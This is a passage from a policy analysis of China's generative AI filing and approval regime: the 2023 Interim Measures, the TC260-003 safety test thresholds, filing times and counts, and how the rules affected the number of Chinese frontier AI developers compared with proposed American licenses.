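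How investors would have reacted is harder to guess. In February 2025 SSI was heading for a valuation above $30 billion with nothing to sell (Nolan, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, 2025). It has since raised a total of about $8 billion for a staff of roughly 50 (FutureSearch, *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, 2026). People who invest on those terms have already accepted a high chance of losing everything, so a license with clear conditions would probably not have deterred them. But they were betting on the founders' talent, which they believed they could judge, and they would not have had the same confidence in judging a new agency that could refuse a license without giving a reason.

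The license's least visible effect would have been to deter some people from starting companies at all. The founders of all eight entrants went ahead and raised the money. Someone who dropped the idea after reading the application form would not appear in any funding database or list of models. The risk of deterrence was greatest for SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection, because the law would already have been in effect when their founders decided whether to start. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot had started before then.

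Economists comparing the number of new laboratories before and after January 2024 would have struggled to tell whether a license had caused any fall. The departures from Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all came in the next eight months, and any investor who saw Inflection stop competing despite raising $1.5 billion had reason to avoid the next startup, with or without a license.

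## China's filing and approval of generative AI models

Since August 2023, China has required developers to get official approval before offering a chatbot to the public. DeepSeek and Moonshot both needed this approval, although they would probably not have needed an American license in 2024. The United States, the only other country with frontier developers, had no comparable requirement until the release controls of June 2026. China is therefore the best available test of whether compulsory approval leaves few developers, but its officials check for different dangers than an American agency would.

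### Which services need a filing

Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the rules took effect on August 15. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Selling access to a model through a programming interface counts as providing a service. Companies and universities that develop or use a model are exempt as long as they do not offer it to the mainland public.

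A Chinese company can therefore train a frontier model, let its own staff use it and show it to investors before filing. Under the Center for AI Policy's American draft, a company would have needed permits for its hardware, its training run and its weights before it had a finished model to show.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means those that could influence what many people think or help them organize. The Measures do not define the phrase, but a general chatbot clearly qualifies. The algorithm filing is older than the rules for generative AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview (解, 任 and 周, 2026), traces it to rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and on synthetic content from January 2023. Filing a generative AI service is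 a separate procedure, so a chatbot provider may have to complete both.

The Chinese word for filing, bei'an, means putting something on record, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) classifies the procedure as a business registration requirement. In practice it is stricter, because officials assess a service before listing it, can reject it, and can suspend a provider that breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem. The filing therefore works as a license to release a public chatbot, but not to develop one.

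### Local and national review

A company applies through the office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, in its province or city. That office examines the application and passes it to the national administration, which makes the final decision and publishes completed filings about every two months.

An application that merely calls a filed model needs only a local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A travel company that added a chat window running on Alibaba's Qwen would register, but it would have to file if it trained its own model or, presumably, retrained Qwen. Either way, it would have to show users the model's name and the filing or registration number.

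This division exempts most companies that build products on other companies' models from the national review, whereas Marcus's 2023 proposal would not have exempted them. It also gives developers with a filed model a modest commercial advantage, because their customers can skip that review.

### What the test measures

In February 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards put numbers on the security assessment. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, sets these minimums:

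| What the company checks | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | At least 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
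| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Data and answers are acceptable if they contain none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, harming the image of the state or spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and, for sensitive uses such as medicine, inaccurate answers.

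Under the requirement in the last row of the table, a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political. The model can decline at most one in twenty of the questions it should answer, which cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

The rules for training data affect a developer much earlier. It must sample each source before collecting from it and drop the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It also must not train on information that Chinese law blocks. This rules out some foreign text that American developers can use, and spending more on compliance doesn't restore access to it. But the restriction applies to every company that files, so it puts a Chinese developer at more of a disadvantage against American competitors than against Chinese ones.

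A provider's duties continue after approval. It needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it should update weekly, and it should update its test questions monthly. It must act against users who enter illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending their service.

The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, and its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign the report. If the company misses a requirement, it can explain how another measure achieves the same effect or how it plans to comply later. The report then concludes that the company partially meets the standard. TC260-003 has no rule for whether officials should accept such a company, so they keep some discretion despite the standard's numerical requirements.

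Most of this has little to do with the dangers that led Altman to ask for a license. Under TC260-003, providers should pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but the document sets no test for any of these. A model can also pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 risky questions, which is far more failure than a license meant to prevent catastrophes could allow.

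A national standard with nearly the same test took effect on November 1, 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) keeps the 90% pass rate for answers and the thresholds for training data, but puts most of the detailed methods in an appendix "for reference". Models must still refuse 95% of the questions they should refuse, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes a guide to the standard. Developers must now cover every language and medium their service offers, and regularly inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behavior). A new section covers models that run on a user's device.

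Companies helped write both documents. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, Baichuan and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were among the drafters in 2024, and DeepSeek and 01.AI joined for the national standard. Critics of licensing in the United States fear that established companies would design the test newcomers must pass. This arrangement does not seem to have kept newcomers out in China. DeepSeek did not help write the first document and Moonshot is not listed as a drafter of either, yet both became frontier developers, while Baichuan, which was a drafter, did not.

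### Time and cost

Beijing officials said the average filing time in the city had fallen to two months by February 2026 and credited individual guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This fits Stern's finding that American medical devices were approved faster once companies and officials knew what evidence was enough. But the average covers only completed filings, so it leaves out companies that gave up or were still waiting. Beijing also had more practice than anywhere else, with 216 filed models at the time.

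A two-month wait is about as long as the shortest waits in the American proposals, but it probably burdens a Chinese developer less, because the developer can meanwhile sell the model abroad and use it to build the next one. A developer also does not seem to need a new filing for every model. The filing number for Alibaba's Qwen service ends in 20230901, apparently a date in September 2023, and it was still in use in October 2026, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). Alibaba has replaced the model behind the service several times since 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one change to an existing filing nationwide in September and October 2026.

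The filing thus appears to cover the service rather than each model, and the company does its own reassessment after an important update. A frontier developer that released four models a year would wait for approval once under this system. If it needed a separate license for each model and every review took two months, it would spend eight months of the year waiting for approval.

Reliable figures for the cost of a filing are hard to find, but the work can be partly estimated from the minimum samples set by TC260-003. It requires at least 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 tests of refusal. If a person needed five minutes for each, checking all 5,600 would take about 470 hours, or three months of one employee's time. Writing the questions, cleaning the data and running the software checks would add to the cost. The total should still be small compared with the roughly $42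 million that a company like MiniMax, at its 2025 rate, would spend on research computing and staff during a two-month wait.

### Refusals and delays

The Cyberspace Administration publishes only completed filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how many it refuses, but some companies do fail at first. In July 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first attempt and received no clear reason. It asked competitors what to change, guessed at the rest and passed on its second attempt, after several months. A newcomer without industry contacts would have found this harder.

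Apple's delay is the best documented. The company launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in other countries in 2024. Its filing in China came through on July 15, 2026, when the regulator listed Apple's service and six others that run on phones, according to 张 (2026) in *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*. In mid-October 2026, Apple had still not released the features in mainland China, Tate (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*.

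Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616. If these are the date Apple applied, the review took thirteen months. China Daily found in records published in October that the industry ministry had added the filing number to the network license for Apple's folding phone. According to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026), Apple planned its first general release on iPhones for December and still needed a further registration to offer the features on tablets and laptops.

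Officials may not have caused all of the delay. *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration* (Li, 2026) describes a service that uses a Chinese partner's model, and Apple had to find that partner first. The regulator may also have been working out how to treat AI that runs on a phone, where it is harder to monitor. If so, Apple was in the same position as the pioneers in Stern's study. The regulator approved seven such services on the same day, eight months after the first national rules for them took effect.

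A frontier developer that could release nothing for thirteen months would fall far behind the seven-month cutoff. A Chinese filing could not put Moonshot that far behind, because Moonshot can release a model in other countries first.

Officials also act against services that are already running. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported in July that the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of products that had completed a filing or registration by the end of October. The total does not separate products that lacked a filing from those that broke some other rule, but it suggests that a good deal of Chinese AI reaches the public without careful review.

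### The number of approved services

The first approvals came two weeks after the Measures took effect. On August 31, 2023, Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public, and Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax opened theirs at about the same time. The first batch included between eight and eleven services, according to press reports. The regulator published its first full list, of 117 services, in April 2024.

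The later totals come from official notices, and some are sums or differences of the numbers those notices report for each period. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, Digital Policy Alert gives those for early 2026, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for the summer.

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
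|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2023 | 8 to 11 | None yet |
| March 2024 | 117 | None published |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Between the end of 2024 and the end of October 2026, the number of filed services quadrupled and the number of registered applications grew ninefold. Filings also sped up, from an average of 37 a month in 2025 to 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, with no sign of a cap.

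The requirement also hasn't stopped people from starting companies. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reported 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months. A narrower count by a government research institute found just over 6,600 AI companies of all kinds in China in June 2026, according to the industry weekly *网信产业动态周报* (2026) from the 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. The gap suggests that most of the 55,000 are very small or exist mainly on paper.

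Hundreds of approvals are good evidence that a government can require permission for every public AI service and still have many providers. They are much weaker evidence about the number of frontier developers, because the list counts services. One company can have several, as Alibaba does with Qwen and its image and video generator, Tongyi Wanxiang. The 133 services added in September and October 2026 included three that run on phones and one designed to imitate a human companion. The standard also lets models that work in a single field leave out test questions on irrelevant subjects. A hospital group that retrained an open-weight model to answer patients' questions would probably be on the same list as DeepSeek.

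The official lists do not separate general foundation models from specialized ones, so the totals can't be used to count foundation models, but the number must be far below 1,245. Most of the filing activity is in a few places. Beijing had over 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30% of the country's total by its own account (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026)), and Shanghai had 207 filed services by late September (Yicai's *上海新增2款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026)).

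### Chinese frontier developers over the same years

Only three Chinese companies were frontier developers in September 2026, when the official list had more than 1,100 services. But that was an increase.

| Date | Filed services | Chinese frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Fewer than 117 | Probably none |
| January 2025 | Just over 300 | At least one: DeepSeek |
| September 2026 | 1,112 | Three: Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek |

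At the end of 2023, a company had to match GPT-4 to be within seven months of the lead, and no Chinese developer had clearly done so. By January 2025, at least one Chinese developer was within that cutoff. DeepSeek was well within it by Raschka's measure when it released R1 that month, and Alibaba may have been within it too.

The filing requirement evidently did not prevent Chinese companies from reaching the frontier, though it may have slowed them or discouraged others. The number of American frontier developers also rose over these years without a licensing requirement, so the Chinese increase is not evidence that approval helped.

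The companies in the table could have reached the frontier without a filing, because they count from the day they first release a model anywhere. Chinese officials control access to Chinese users, which affects a developer's revenue at home. An American license to train or release a model would affect whether the model existed or reached any users.

### Why some Chinese developers fell back

While the number of developers at the frontier rose, other well-known Chinese startups gave up training the largest models. Baichuan turned to medicine. In January 2025, part of the training team at 01.AI, which was founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and Lee said that only large companies could afford to keep pursuing the biggest models. Baichuan had been in the first batch of approvals, and 01.AI was helping to write the national standard at around the time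 it withdrew, so neither seems to have stopped because it could not satisfy the regulator.

Chips are a more plausible cause. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. Scarcity raises the fixed cost of entry because a company has to pay more for each chip or use worse ones. It also helps large groups such as Alibaba, which can spread their chips over many products and rent out the rest. But the shortage affected every Chinese developer, so it explains the gap between Chinese and American developers better than it explains why Moonshot succeeded and Baichuan retreated.

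Price competition hurt the startups more. In May 2024, DeepSeek released a model at a very low price, and within weeks Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had cut their own prices by as much as 97% or made some models free. In the free-entry model, halving what a company can earn from the same customers has the same effect as doubling its fixed costs. Large groups could cover their losses with money from their other businesses, while startups had to ask investors for more money.

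ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 382 million monthly users, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). An independent startup would find it very hard to win these users back by charging for a similar product. The Georgetown researchers who translated the national standard think competition and the rules put pressure on each other, and they doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese developers.

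Capital was scarce when 01.AI and Baichuan changed course, but the surviving developers have since raised plenty. Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) in a July 2026 share sale, according to Merits & Tree. That would pay for almost eight years of research computing and staff at its 2025 rate, although its spending has surely grown. DeepSeek was reportedly trying to raise 50 billion, presumably in yuan (about $7 billion). AI companies in Beijing alone raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of the year.

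The size of the market helps explain investors' interest. The National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security Technology (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心) reported that China's AI model and development software segment grew by 189% in 2025. The segment still made up only 7% of the country's 1.2 trillion yuan AI industry, which left about 84 billion yuan ($12 billion) shared among all the model makers.

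Low prices and the lack of capital in 2024 and 2025 therefore seem to have determined which startups dropped out, while limited access to chips seems to have kept the rest behind American developers. The filing requirement can only have played a small part, because complying cost far less than a training run and the companies that fell back had met the requirement or were well placed to meet it.

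### Foreign models

The system has been much less open to foreign models. The Interim Measures let officials use technical means against services from abroad that break Chinese rules, and foreign investors remain subject to separate restrictions. TC260-003 went further, requiring any provider that built on another company's foundation model to use one that had completed a filing. A Chinese startup therefore could not comply by rebranding a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The national standard's main chapters no longer contain that rule, but local registration is still available only for applications that use a filed model.

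No American frontier model is known to have completed a filing, and the filing system is only part of the reason. China blocked ChatGPT before the Measures existed, and OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China and cut off developers there in July 2024. OpenAI might not sell its models there even if China approved them. A company that did apply would have to meet the limits on training data and make its model answer questions about Chinese history in ways regulators accept, and it could lose customers or employees at home for doing so.

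A foreign company can instead use a Chinese developer's models in its service. Apple got its service approved using Alibaba's models, so the approval gave Alibaba a large customer without adding a foreign competitor.

Keeping American models out probably increased the number of Chinese frontier developers. In the free-entry model, each of three equal companies earns S/16 before fixed costs. If five more entered, each of the eight would earn S/81, or about 80% less. The real effect would be smaller, because more than three companies compete in China and the Chinese developers also sell abroad. But while they were still catching up, few of them could easily have afforded to lose Chinese customers to OpenAI and Google.

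The United States has not closed its market in return. In August 2026, the White House decided that Chinese open-weight models would not need American safety tests, according to the 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. Businesses in the United States could therefore choose among all eight developers at the frontier in September, compared with three for businesses in China that wanted to offer the public an approved chatbot.
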